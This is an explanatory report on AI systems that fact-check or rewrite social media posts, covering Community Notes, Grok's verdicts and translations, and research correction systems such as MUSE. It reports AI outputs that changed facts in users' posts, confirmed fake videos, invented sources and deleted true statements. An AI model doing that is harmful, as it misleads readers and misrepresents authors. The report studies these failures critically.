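# Risks of using AI to rewrite public claims into officially correct versions

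## What does it mean for an AI to rewrite a public claim?

Social media companies correct some of what people post, sometimes because governments order them to, and they increasingly use artificial intelligence to do it. Most of the AI systems they use are large language models (LLMs), which learn to read and write from huge amounts of text. An LLM can judge whether a statement is true, draft a correction to appear beside it, or write a new version to replace it. Readers see the result presented as the accurate version and rarely learn how the system arrived at it.

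Take an invented post:

> The council shut Mill Road bridge because 11 of its 14 beams are cracked. They've known for years!

Suppose the council's own inspection report lists cracks in only 4 beams. The figure of 11 is a claim, meaning a statement that someone can check against evidence, and it is wrong. "They've known for years" is also a claim, but the report contains no evidence for or against it. A platform could respond to the wrong figure in several ways.

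| Intervention | What a reader sees |
|---|---|
| Removal | No post, or a notice that the platform took it down |
| Lower ranking | The post as the author wrote it, if the reader comes across it at all |
| Warning label | The post, with a banner such as "False information" |
| Annotation | The post, with a note underneath: "The inspection report lists cracks in 4 of 14 beams", and a link |
| Chatbot reply on request | The post, and among the replies a chatbot's answer to a user who asked whether it was true |
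| Replacement of the words | "The council closed Mill Road bridge after an inspection found cracks in 4 of its 14 beams." |
| Regeneration of a reference work | If the error had reached an encyclopedia: a new article on the bridge, which an AI wrote along with all the others, giving 4 beams |

An AI can correct a public claim by annotating it, which leaves the original words visible beside the correction, or by replacing the original words. Suppose a post about beams gives a disputed figure and makes an accusation against the council. Someone who reads the annotated post can compare the two figures, open the link in the annotation and still side with the author. Someone who reads the replacement sees a single sentence and no sign that anybody disagreed. The replacement also omits the accusation, which nobody had checked and found false, because it didn't fit in a short statement about beams.

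### What platforms do in late 2026

According to *Community Notes*, Meta's guide to its correction programme, the company, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, removes misinformation only in narrow cases, mainly when it is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference in political processes. Under this policy, the bridge post would stay up.

Meta's third-party fact-checking programme combines lower ranking with warning labels. Independent fact-checkers rate posts, and Meta shows those rated false to fewer people and notifies users who shared them, according to PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site that took part. Meta has closed the programme in the United States but still runs it elsewhere.

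Community Notes is the best-known form of annotation. Users of X, formerly Twitter, write notes on posts, and a note becomes public only when other users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Meta runs a similar programme in the United States. X now lets AI draft some of its notes, and users can also ask Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, whether a post is true. Grok replies publicly.

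Replacement is less common. Google has put its own AI-written headlines on publishers' articles in its Discover feed, and Pixel Envy's *Generative Clickbait, Brought to You by Google and Meta* describes some of them as entirely misleading. The one prominent example of regeneration is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes.

### Does any platform silently rewrite posts?

As of early December 2026, there is no public reporting of a large platform silently rewriting users' posts to correct them. Platforms do alter people's words for other reasons, and those cases are the closest available evidence on replacing users' words.

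404 Media's *Instagram Is Generating Inaccurate SEO Bait for Your Posts* reported in December 2025 that Instagram was generating headlines for users' posts without their knowledge. Users complained that the headlines misrepresented them. Few users would have noticed the headlines, because they were in the pages' code and appeared only in search results, according to Engadget's *Instagram is generating SEO-bait headlines for its users' posts*.

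AI translation reaches much further. X has used Grok to translate posts automatically since spring 2026, according to Mendès France (2026) in *La traduction par IA, nouvel eldorado des radicalités en ligne*. The translation replaces the original text, with a "Show original" link beside it. PiunikaWeb (2026) found that the off switch X added in April worked for only one language at a time. Threads is testing automatic translation for American readers, starting with posts in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Threads tests automatic post translations*.

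Grok's translations sometimes changed the facts in a post. *¿En España, en Italia o en Francia?* (2026), an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, began with a Spanish post that had two million views and showed a supposed clash with police. The post opened with a Spanish flag and the words "In Spain". When Maldita.es changed its account's language setting, the post showed a French flag and named France, then did the same for Italy. In another post, "a Spanish woman" became an Italian one. An Italian reader could have mistaken a story about Spain for local news, and some of the altered posts carried messages against migration.

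Two further cases rest on screenshots and video from users. A post asking "What is your opinion on Israel?", with more than four million views, was translated into English as an opinion that called Israel a resilient nation with a vibrant culture and then asked for the reader's view. A Persian post about "operatives of the evil Mohammad" was translated as one about evil Zionist and Jewish operatives. When Maldita.es tested the Israel post, the error no longer appeared, but the platform's mistake had left the author's post with a Community Note warning readers about the translation.

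The Maldita.es cases show that an LLM asked only to translate a text can replace one country with another or invent an opinion, and that readers of the translation may have no reason to press "Show original". None of the translations was meant to correct anyone, and Maldita.es gives no error rate.

### Who makes a version official?

An official version is the wording that a government, institution or platform presents as correct. Sometimes a public body declares it, as when the council announces that 4 beams are cracked, or a minister with the legal power to do so orders a platform to display that figure. At other times a platform shows one wording by default without anyone declaring it official. For a French reader, "In France" was the official version of that police video in this weaker sense, though no one at X had decided that it was true.

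People can question, sue or vote out the author of a declared version, but a default is unsigned, and most readers won't think of it as a decision. If a platform's system treats public bodies as its most reliable sources, the council's figure can become the platform's default without any order from the council. In the Mill Road case, the correction would then come from the body that the post accuses.

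The operator is the company or public body that runs a correcting system and chooses its sources, instructions and thresholds. Operators don't always accept the role. Meta writes that contributors, not Meta, decide which notes people write and publish. But Meta requires contributors to submit ten ratings before any of their ratings count, exempts advertisements from notes, and removes notes that break its own rules. Leaving the individual verdicts to users does limit Meta's power, but Meta sets the conditions under which users reach them.

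A false correction marks a true claim as wrong or replaces one error with another. Suppose a second inspection had found the 11 cracked beams the post claimed, but the system looked up the older report. Its note would then wrongly correct a true claim. If the post was wrong, the system might still misread a table and replace the post's number with 2, which is also wrong.

### The case for automation

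The case for using AI to correct public claims depends largely on who else would do it. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking partnerships and adopt Community Notes instead. Testing began that March, and three weeks later the notes went public and the US fact-checking programme closed, according to *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (AFP, in the Buenos Aires Times, 2026). In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries. Fact-checking continues unchanged there for now, but Meta says it will move away from fact-checking once it is confident that notes work.

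According to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, urged the company not to treat Community Notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking. The board had already advised against launching notes in countries that are highly polarised or have organised disinformation networks.

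That decision cost fact-checkers a lot of money. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries. Meta's programme supplied an average of 34.3% of their revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% a year earlier, and TikTok's share fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. About 76% called themselves financially vulnerable or in crisis, and 38.3% cut staff. They also covered less, with the share checking claims about climate science falling from 75.2% to 55.5%.

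The number of fact-checking projects has fallen less than their budgets, and most fact-checkers are still working, though with fewer colleagues. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), a count by the Duke Reporters' Lab, found 437 active projects in June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 but up from about 180 ten years earlier. Ten projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped.

Fact-checkers could never have kept up, even at full strength. In the network's survey, 61.7% of organisations have ten or fewer full-time staff. Volunteers add many more people, but they don't always work on the claims fact-checkers would choose. Meta reports 1.4 million contributors in the United States and more than 50,000 notes, which Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates as 0.036 notes per contributor, or one for every 28 people. Meta says that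 notes now label twice as many posts a day as its US fact-checkers did.

Meta may well be right that Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking, but the two cover mostly different posts. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) checked for notes on the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had one, compared with 20.5% on X. These figures measure overlap with one newsroom's choices, so a low figure doesn't mean that volunteers are inactive. Still, the posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud.

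An LLM could in principle read all of them. Meta says that AI already does half of its content review and that the share will grow by the end of 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). Content review mostly means enforcing platform rules rather than deciding how many beams are cracked, but Meta's example shows that a company can run AI over posts at this scale.

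AI drafting can also save time, which matters because a correction that arrives the next day misses most of the people who saw the post. The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours market solutions over regulation, puts the delay for notes that people wrote unaided at up to 15 hours. X's newer system starts an AI draft as soon as a top-rated contributor flags a post, and other contributors then improve and rate it. This removes the wait for a first draft, but raters must still agree on a note before it appears, and the system doesn't speed up that step.

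Speed also matters most when a story is new, which is when an LLM has the most difficulty checking it. The LLM has learned nothing about an event that began an hour ago, so it must rely on what it can look up, which may be the same rumours it is supposed to check. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) cites Grok answers from 2025 that wrongly blamed a trans pilot for a helicopter crash. The marketing researcher Cameron Martel told Glauser that AI does well with old, thoroughly debunked myths, and suggested that it pass breaking news to human fact-checkers.

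Phil Chetwynd, AFP's global news director, argues that notes work only when their writers can draw on accurate reporting and fact-checks. AFP has an interest in saying so because it earns money from Meta's programme, but the point also applies to LLMs. An LLM can correct the bridge post only if somebody has inspected the bridge and either the council has published the result or a reporter has asked for it. Making corrections cheaper doesn't fund that work, and may leave less money for it. Fact-checkers mostly want AI as an assistant. In the network's survey, 53.3% had built it into their work and 73% expected it to play a supporting role over the next three years. The share expecting it to take the lead fell from 12.9% to 5.8%.

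Automation therefore addresses a real shortage, but it brings four risks. First, at high volume, even a system that is right nearly every time can put false corrections on many accurate posts. Second, a rewrite can get the facts right and still lose meaning, as when the accusation against the council disappeared. Third, authority becomes concentrated in the few operators whose models and preferred sources determine what millions of people read. Fourth, readers who catch the system in a false correction may trust it less, even when its later corrections are right.

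## How does an AI system turn a false claim into a corrected one?

A correcting system usually works in six steps. It picks out a claim, restates it so that it makes sense alone, looks up evidence, reaches a verdict, drafts a correction, and then publishes or drops the draft. Each step builds on the one before, so an early mistake tends to survive to the end. Most research on such systems concerns replacement, in which the output is a new version of the claim. The best-tested exception is a system called MUSE, which writes annotations.

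### From a post to a published correction

The Mill Road post claims that the council shut the bridge, that 11 of its 14 beams are cracked, that the cracks are the reason for the closure, and that the council has known for years. A system first has to notice these claims, and whether it does can depend on what the user asks for. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tested LLMs with 300 false premises placed in ordinary instructions, such as a request to explain why GPT-4's parameter count reached 10 trillion, and found that the routine framing suppresses correction. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise the bridge post may therefore get a summary that repeats the claim about 11 cracked beams.

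Next, the system restates the claim, because "They've known for years!" is useless as a search query. *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system, built to correct the answers of other LLMs, that splits a text into short sentences with one piece of information each and replaces pronouns with names. The accusation would become "The council has known for years that beams in Mill Road bridge are cracked." Splitting can lose the connection between the pieces, though. If a post says the council shut the bridge because its beams are cracked, the system may confirm the closure and the cracks without checking the "because". If the council actually shut the bridge for resurfacing, the system would miss the error.

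Retrieval also fails in more mundane ways. In *Mask-to-Correct+*, Santra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran five search methods on the false claim "One Dance was by a Mexican", about a song by the Canadian rapper Drake. Two methods found the song. The top results from the other three were pages on the Mexican Hat Dance, an American ballet company and a 2003 Canadian film. The method that returned the ballet company had the best average search quality of the five.

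AI systems correct false claims less well without retrieval. *CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well LLMs could find and fix errors planted in Chinese news, legal, financial and medical texts. On texts with factual errors, GLM-4.7 scored 29.8 out of 100 from memory and 62.7 with search results. The score combines the share of errors a model fixes with the share of its edits that are right.

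The system then weighs the evidence it found. In the IBM system, every statement starts with a 50% chance of being true, and a passage from a source the operator considers reliable starts at 99%. An LLM estimates whether each passage supports or contradicts each statement, and the system combines these estimates into a probability that the statement is true. It labels the statement true if the probability is above 50%, false if below, and unverified if exactly 50%.

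Conflicting sources can lead a system to the wrong verdict. In one of Kai and colleagues' test cases, the text gave a government statistic as 136. Two search results agreed, but another gave 123. Their most elaborate system searched again, found that the source giving 123 was out of date, and left the text alone. A system that relied only on that source would have replaced a correct figure with an outdated one.

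A system that rewrites text must also decide what to do with unverified statements. The IBM system flags them for removal. That is sensible when correcting an LLM's answer, but on a resident's post it would delete the accusation against the council simply because the search found nothing about it.

Drafting usually means writing several candidates and choosing one. Santra and colleagues' system makes up to ten copies of a claim, blanks out a different phrase in each, and has an LLM fill the gaps from the evidence. It then scores every candidate, along with the original claim:

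score = ½ × (support from the evidence) + ½ × (similarity to the original wording)

Scoring a correction partly on its similarity to the original claim discourages needless rewriting, but it can also lead the system to keep an error. For the false claim "The Giver is a TV show", the unchanged sentence got 0.975 for support and 1.0 for similarity, an average of 0.99. The correct version, "The Giver is a film", got 0.997 and 0.767, an average of 0.88, so the system kept the false claim.

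Finally, a person or a system must approve the draft. On X, human raters do this. The IBM system accepts a rewrite if the share of supported statements goes up, and repeats the process until that share reaches a set level or stops rising. The share can rise even when a rewrite loses true statements. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had people check 30 of the system's corrections, where the original answers contained on average 2.3 wrong statements and 4.4 right ones. The system fixed 67.4% of the wrong statements but lost 27.7% of the right ones, or roughly 1.6 errors fixed and 1.2 true statements lost per answer.

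### What counts as a correction

The formal version of the task comes from Thorne and Vlachos (2021), in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*. Call the claim *c* and the evidence that the system retrieves for it *E(c)*. The system must produce a new claim *c′* such that

*E(c)* ⊨ *c′*

where ⊨ means "supports". They set three requirements. Readers must be able to understand *c′* without further context, the evidence must support it, and the change must be aimed at the error in *c*.

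A system correcting the claim "France is in South America" should write "France is in Europe". The rewrite "France is a republic" would be readable and supported by an encyclopedia article on France, but it would be a bad correction because the original claim was about where France is.

Without the last requirement, a system could "correct" any false claim by replacing it with an unrelated truth. Thorne and Vlachos found that their own systems did this. One rewrite replaced a claim about the length of Maria Theresa's reign with a claim about her date of birth. Another stayed on the subject but gave almost no information, changing "Poldark aired on HBO" to "Poldark premiered on TV" because the retrieved evidence didn't name the channel.

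In 2021, researchers had little to train on, since hardly anyone had collected false claims paired with their corrections. So they hid words in ordinary claims and trained a model to restore them from evidence. To correct a new claim, one program blanked out the suspicious words and the model filled the gaps. This works only if the program blanks out the right words. For the claim that the film *Ghost* came out in 1994, it blanked out almost everything except "1994", so the model couldn't correct the date even with evidence that gave 1990. *CECOR* (2026) reports that systems of this type still have this weakness, and that the whole correction often fails beyond repair if they misplace the error. Claims that depend on several linked facts are especially hard to correct, because blanking out a word or two doesn't easily capture what is wrong with them.

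In 2021, Thorne and Vlachos reported results that are now dated. Their best system without training on example corrections succeeded on 24% of claims, though one variant reached 40% in their human ratings. A system trained on real corrections succeeded on 69% when it was given the right evidence and 49% when it had to find its own. Much of the difficulty was in finding the evidence, even for simple claims drawn from Wikipedia.

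### Leaving true claims alone

A system that receives posts from the public will also receive true ones, and the original task handled these badly. People built the test data by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and used the original sentences as the reference answers. Some altered sentences were still true, so a system that left one unchanged would fail to match the reference answer.

In *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction*, Huang, Chan and Ji (2023) argued that a claim needs no edit if the evidence already supports it, so they defined the task to require the original claim as the output in that case. Their system includes the original claim among the candidate corrections, so it can select the claim unchanged.

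They also wanted every correction to come from the evidence, even if another rewrite would be true. In their example, the evidence supports "COVID-19 is highly contagious", but a system writes that most people who catch the disease recover. That is accurate, but the evidence doesn't support it, and a reader could take it to mean that precautions are pointless.

A system can be good at fixing false claims and still damage true ones. *The student becomes the master* (Ashok, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) describes SciFix, a system for correcting scientific claims. Given the right evidence, SciFix corrected 84.73% of false claims on one dataset. When claims were already true, it returned only 65.82% of them unaltered. The rest include harmless rewordings, because the researchers counted a claim as unaltered only if every character matched. They were pleasantly surprised by the figure, since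 they had never trained the system to leave claims unchanged. Its design even rewards drafts whose meaning differs from the input, which makes sense only if the input is false.

Newer systems write better corrections, but their results on true claims are still worrying. On a Wikipedia test, Santra and colleagues' system has a SARI score of 50.7, compared with 39.4 for a version of Huang and colleagues' system. SARI runs from 0 to 100 and compares the words a system added, kept and deleted with those in a reference answer. Santra and colleagues' system scores 64.0 on false claims and 34.1 on true ones.

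That gap is a poor measure of damage, because SARI penalizes harmless edits such as changing "the left hand side of the Trebbia River" to "the left bank". It also gives little credit for leaving claims alone. When the researchers set the scoring formula to count only similarity to the original, which makes the system return every claim unchanged, the result was 21. The 34.1 therefore doesn't show how many true claims the system made worse. The researchers tested only Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, open models that were already old by 2026, because they lacked the resources for larger or commercial ones.

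In a more direct test, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave their system 100 claims that they took to be true, each with some passages that supported it and some that contradicted it. Another LLM then judged whether the output still meant the same thing. It judged the meaning preserved in 87 cases when the system ran on the model Mixtral, 78 on Granite and 60 on Llama 3.3. Models simply instructed to answer from retrieved passages preserved the meaning in at most 13 cases. The system changed about three times as many true claims on Llama 3.3 as on Mixtral, and readers of a correction would not know which model it ran on.

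More capable LLMs also tend to make needless edits when told to correct a text. Kai and colleagues included some texts with no errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 with search results made 1.09 edits per 100 characters on these clean texts, more than the 0.94 it made on texts full of mixed errors. Many of the needless edits were stylistic, and the models justified them with phrases such as "more formal". A version that planned its work and checked each edit cut the rate on clean texts to 0.39. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable and may make fewer needless edits, but none of these studies tested them.

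Fact-checkers focus on false and misleading claims because those do the most harm, so true claims are scarce in the data. *VeriTaS* (2026), a benchmark for automated fact-checking, reports that only about 0.3% of published fact-checks concern a claim that turns out to be sound. To balance its test, *VeriTaS* used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite about 32,000 false or misleading claims into accurate ones, guided by the reason each claim had failed. The benchmark's own rating process then removed only 0.6% of the rewrites because they still didn't rate as sound, and 9.9% because the ratings disagreed too much. LLMs can now rewrite a claim well once somebody has worked out what is wrong with it. However, the rewrites didn't always sound like posts, and the benchmark dropped a further 23.1%, largely to remove claims that were too specific or that people would be unlikely to share.

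### MUSE

Annotating a claim avoids some of these dangers, since it deletes nothing. *Customized large language models can outperform Community Notes in correcting misinformation* (Zhou, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes MUSE, a system designed at the University of Washington that takes a social media post and explains, with links, what is accurate and inaccurate in it.

MUSE, an AI system that corrects false posts, turns a post into several search queries, leaving out emojis and opinions and separating multiple claims. If the post has a picture, MUSE first describes it in words, including any text in the image and the names of public figures. It then discards irrelevant pages and sorts the rest by publisher, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets for accuracy and political bias. The 2,445 acceptable publishers fall into three tiers, with the US Centers for Disease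 Control and Prevention and *Nature* in the top tier and *Forbes* and *USA Today* in the lowest. MUSE works down the tiers until it has two pages that refute the post or runs out of credible pages, and then an LLM writes the response from the evidence. The process takes about two minutes and costs about 20 cents.

The researchers tested it on 247 posts from X that already had Community Notes. Ten people with fact-checking experience rated the responses without knowing who or what had written them.

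| Response | Expert rating out of 10 | Explanations that were fully accurate |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 8.1 | 70% |
| Highly rated Community Notes | 6.3 | 55% |
| GPT-4 without search | 5.9 | 47% |
| Average Community Notes | 5.2 | 37% |

MUSE used only web pages that existed before the post appeared, whereas people wrote their notes an average of 14 hours after it. Its lead held for posts on the left and the right, and for posts where it cited no existing fact-check. The experts agreed only moderately on overall quality, and less on several of the more specific criteria, but a lead of 1.8 points is large.

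MUSE used GPT-4 in that test, and newer models might make the rest of the system unnecessary. The researchers have since tested GPT-5.5 on its own. About 43% of its references either didn't open or didn't support what it had written, compared with 2% for MUSE. GPT-5.5 had no web search in that comparison, but commercial chatbots now have search built in. Zhou and colleagues reply that these products don't reveal how they choose their sources, whereas anyone can inspect MUSE's list.

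Three in ten of MUSE's explanations weren't fully accurate. The test also provides little evidence about true posts, since only 3% of the sample, or about seven posts, were accurate and not misleading. MUSE's search is biased toward refutation, because it can stop early after finding two refutations but has no matching rule for two confirmations. This saves time when posts are mostly misleading, but nobody has shown how the search performs on a platform's ordinary mix of posts.

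### Supported by the evidence, or true?

Every system described here checks a correction against the documents it retrieved. The formula *E(c)* ⊨ *c′* describes how the evidence relates to the correction, but not whether the evidence is right. In their evaluation, Huang and colleagues write that "we assume all evidence is free of factual error". Under that assumption, any supported correction is true. The assumption is reasonable for an experiment with Wikipedia passages, but a platform can't make it.

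If a system uses the outdated inspection report to change the Mill Road post's 11 cracked beams to 4, the correction is false but still meets all three of Thorne and Vlachos' requirements, because the new sentence is readable, the evidence supports it, and it changes only the disputed figure. The rule about leaving supported claims alone doesn't protect the resident's claim either, because the retrieved evidence contradicts it.

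A better LLM can reduce this risk by searching again, as the one with the conflicting statistics did. But searching again helps only if the second inspection is online where automated tools can read it. Ranking sources by reliability can increase the risk. If the operator lists the council as a reliable source, the council's old report starts at 99%, and a resident's photographs of the other seven cracks start lower or don't count at all. MUSE would not use the photographs unless an approved publisher had reported on them.

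When a story is too new for good evidence to exist, a system's output should state that. Zhou and colleagues show an example of MUSE doing this, but they haven't systematically tested whether it can identify such cases or withhold a correction when it should.

The answer keys researchers use to score these systems can be wrong. The Wikipedia test that Santra and colleagues used lists "Great white sharks have never killed people" as a true claim. Their system changed it to "Great white sharks have killed people" and lost points for the correction.

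## How often are the corrections wrong, and what does that mean at scale?

Almost all the evidence on how often AI corrections are wrong comes from verdicts that appear beside a claim, mostly Grok's replies on X. Evidence on AI that replaces the claim itself is limited to small laboratory tests, such as those of IBM's system.

### Grok and the professionals

X users ask Grok to check more posts than any newsroom could. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) examines English-language fact-checking requests sent between February and September 2025 to Grok and a similar bot from Perplexity, an AI search company. The newest version of the paper puts the total at 1,555,275, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026). Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that "@grok is this true" was the most common message sent to Grok in the six months after X added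 it.

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 exchanges in many languages from spring 2025 and found that Grok's replies usually reach small audiences. A wrong reply therefore tends to mislead the person who asked and few others.

To find out how good the answers were, Renault and colleagues compared them with the ratings of professional fact-checkers. They have since revised the results:

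| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the comparison | 100 | 188 |
| Grok agreed with a professional | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Professionals agreed with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |

In February the researchers reported that the Grok bot agreed with professionals significantly less often than the professionals agreed among themselves. In the September version, which tested Grok-3, the gap was 1.4 points, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 188 posts. On these newer figures, the 2025 model agreed with the professionals about as often as another professional would have, but the professionals disagreed with each other on about four posts in ten.

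### What "accuracy" means when professionals disagree

When a company says its fact-checking system is 90% accurate, it means the system's verdicts matched somebody's verdicts 90% of the time. If professional fact-checkers often disagree with each other, even a system that never made a mistake would disagree with any given fact-checker on many posts.

A rough calculation shows how many. Suppose every post has one right verdict, and each professional finds it independently with the same probability *q*. If two professionals who are both wrong never choose the same wrong verdict, they agree only when both are right, so *q*² = 0.593 and *q* is about 0.77. If there are only two possible verdicts, two professionals who are both wrong always agree with each other, and

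*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.593

which makes *q* about 0.72. A flawless system would therefore match one of these professionals only 72% to 77% of the time. A system that scored 90% would be reproducing the professional's mistakes. The assumptions are crude, since fact-checkers read the same news reports and some posts have no single right verdict, but they show why a very high score against one fact-checker should make a reader suspicious.

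Many disagreements are matters of degree. In the February version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both rated. They contradicted each other, with one calling a post true and the other false, on only 13.6%. Wack and Warren saw the same pattern when two people sorted 100 of Grok's replies by verdict. The two people agreed on 84% of the replies when "mixed" and "declined" were among the options, and on 99% of the replies that both sorted as true or false. A developer can therefore improve a system's score by leaving out the middle categories.

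Fact-checkers can also disagree because they are judging different things. Someone who looks only at the number of beams in the Mill Road post would rate it false. Someone who thinks its main point is that cracks closed the bridge might call it partly true, and someone working after a new inspection had found 11 cracked beams would call it true. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) argue that any score depends on which claims the testers chose, the date they judged them for and the sources they accepted. They built a Japanese test of 1,913 claims that fixes all three. Two more people relabelled 50 of the claims using the same passages as the original annotators, and all the labels matched on 94% of them. Sharing a passage makes agreement much easier, and the passage could still be wrong. But the contrast with 59.3% suggests that much of the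 disagreement on X is about what a post claims and which sources to believe.

Professionals using approved sources couldn't tell whether 29% of those Japanese claims were true or false, although nearly every claim had web pages for them to inspect. A system that must answer "true" or "false" will get such claims wrong however capable it is. All six LLMs in the test also did worse on claims that directly answered a user's question than on supporting details. Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers, so a model could score well overall and still do poorly on the claims readers care about most.

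### What good evidence adds

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked over 18 years. Each model had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact had given. For each rating, the researchers scored the model on both the claims it missed and the claims it wrongly gave that rating, then averaged the six scores. A perfect model would score 1, and blind guessing would score about 0.17 if the ratings were equally common.

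Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models working from memory scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3. Versions that reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's rarely found relevant sources. Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised the best combination's score from 0.27 to 0.90.

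The low scores understate the models' accuracy because a model got no credit for answering "False" where PolitiFact had said "Pants on Fire." The 0.90 overstates it because the models had PolitiFact's reasoning in front of them when they predicted its ratings. That result shows that an LLM can apply an existing fact-check, but it provides little evidence of how well an LLM would judge a claim that nobody has checked.

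Publishing a fact-check doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will use it, either. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. It received misinformation both before and after it had written about that material.

### When the news is an hour old

During the Israel-Iran war of June 2025, Grok responded to claims that nobody had yet checked. In *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, researchers at the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online disinformation, identified nearly 130,000 of Grok's posts about the conflict from 12 to 15 June.

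An uploader presented an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport as real, and it got more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared under the video, 31% of the replies confirmed that it showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Others placed it in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute, so people who asked the same question could get opposite answers. It also wrongly identified the words "Gaza" and "Beirut Airport" in the video, where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

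Grok began citing the note within about a minute after it appeared and used it 67 times to say that the video was fake, though a few replies still called the video real. Grok's answers improved because of the volunteers who wrote and rated the note.

Grok also made errors when it relied on accurate sources. It called another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, authentic because CBS News, Newsweek and CNN had correctly reported attacks on Israel. By contrast, it responded consistently to a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, replying more than 170 times that it couldn't verify the claim. DFRLab picked out striking cases, so its 31% is the error rate for one video, not for Grok in general.

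Grok again relied on human fact-checking when war returned in 2026. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* counts how often Grok mentioned Factnameh, the Persian-language fact-checking service that ASL19 publishes. There were 3 mentions on 27 February, the day before the war began, 147 the next day, and 560 by the ceasefire on 8 April. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations in that time. ASL19 found that Grok still missed some manipulated images, but it studied only replies that cited Factnameh, so its findings don't show how often this happened.

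In March 2026, Indicator noted research suggesting that Grok may be right more often than wrong overall, but strongly advised against trusting it on any single breaking story or war image.

### Have newer systems fixed this?

Newer systems are clearly useful, but nobody has published a clean comparison with older ones. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in its *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* (August 2025) that the leading models spread false claims 35% of the time. Its July 2026 test with the US broadcaster NPR used different claims, so the two results don't establish a trend.

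For that test, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers put 30 questions to six chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. The questions were based on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. Half were neutral, and half assumed the false story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

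The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results. NPR passed an answer only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion, so the failures include muddled answers. Meta AI, for example, attributed one invented story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and cast doubt on it in the sixth paragraph.

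The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's debunked most of the false stories, while Bing's failed on most of the questions where they appeared. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 AI tools on ten false pro-China claims. The tools repeated the claims more often in Mandarin (33% of the time) than in English (24%).

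Even when given the evidence, the newest models sometimes add things that aren't in it. *GauntletScore* (2026), a report on an automated checking system, cites a leaderboard of 22 October 2026 that measures how often models do this. The hallucination rate ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% among the latest models from four leading companies, including OpenAI and Google. *GauntletScore* uses these results to argue for checking an LLM's output claim by claim. An annotation that links to the right inspection report could still contain a sentence that the report doesn't support.

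A correction can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compared the reasoning of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B about scientific claims with that of human fact-checkers. Only 19.0%, 11.9% and 10.2% of the models' lines of reasoning, respectively, matched the humans'. Most of the others were still relevant and sufficient, and the paper accepted 80% to 87% of each model's reasoning overall. The remaining 13% to 20% matters because a note shows readers the reasoning as well as the verdict.

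Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, is much more impressed. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes how he ran an AI agent overnight on 82 photos circulating on X in November 2026. One supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game in 2004. The agent noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found that the Xbox edition didn't come out until June 2005. Caulfield calls the 82 checks brilliant and predicts that every fact-checker will be supervising a process like this by mid-2027.

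Caulfield's account and DFRLab's are compatible. Grok answers in about a minute, often about events that are still unfolding. Caulfield's agent could run all night with instructions he had tuned on a couple of hundred examples, and many of its photos were variations on fakes that people had debunked years earlier. He says the results need human validation, and he doesn't report how many of the 82 were wrong.

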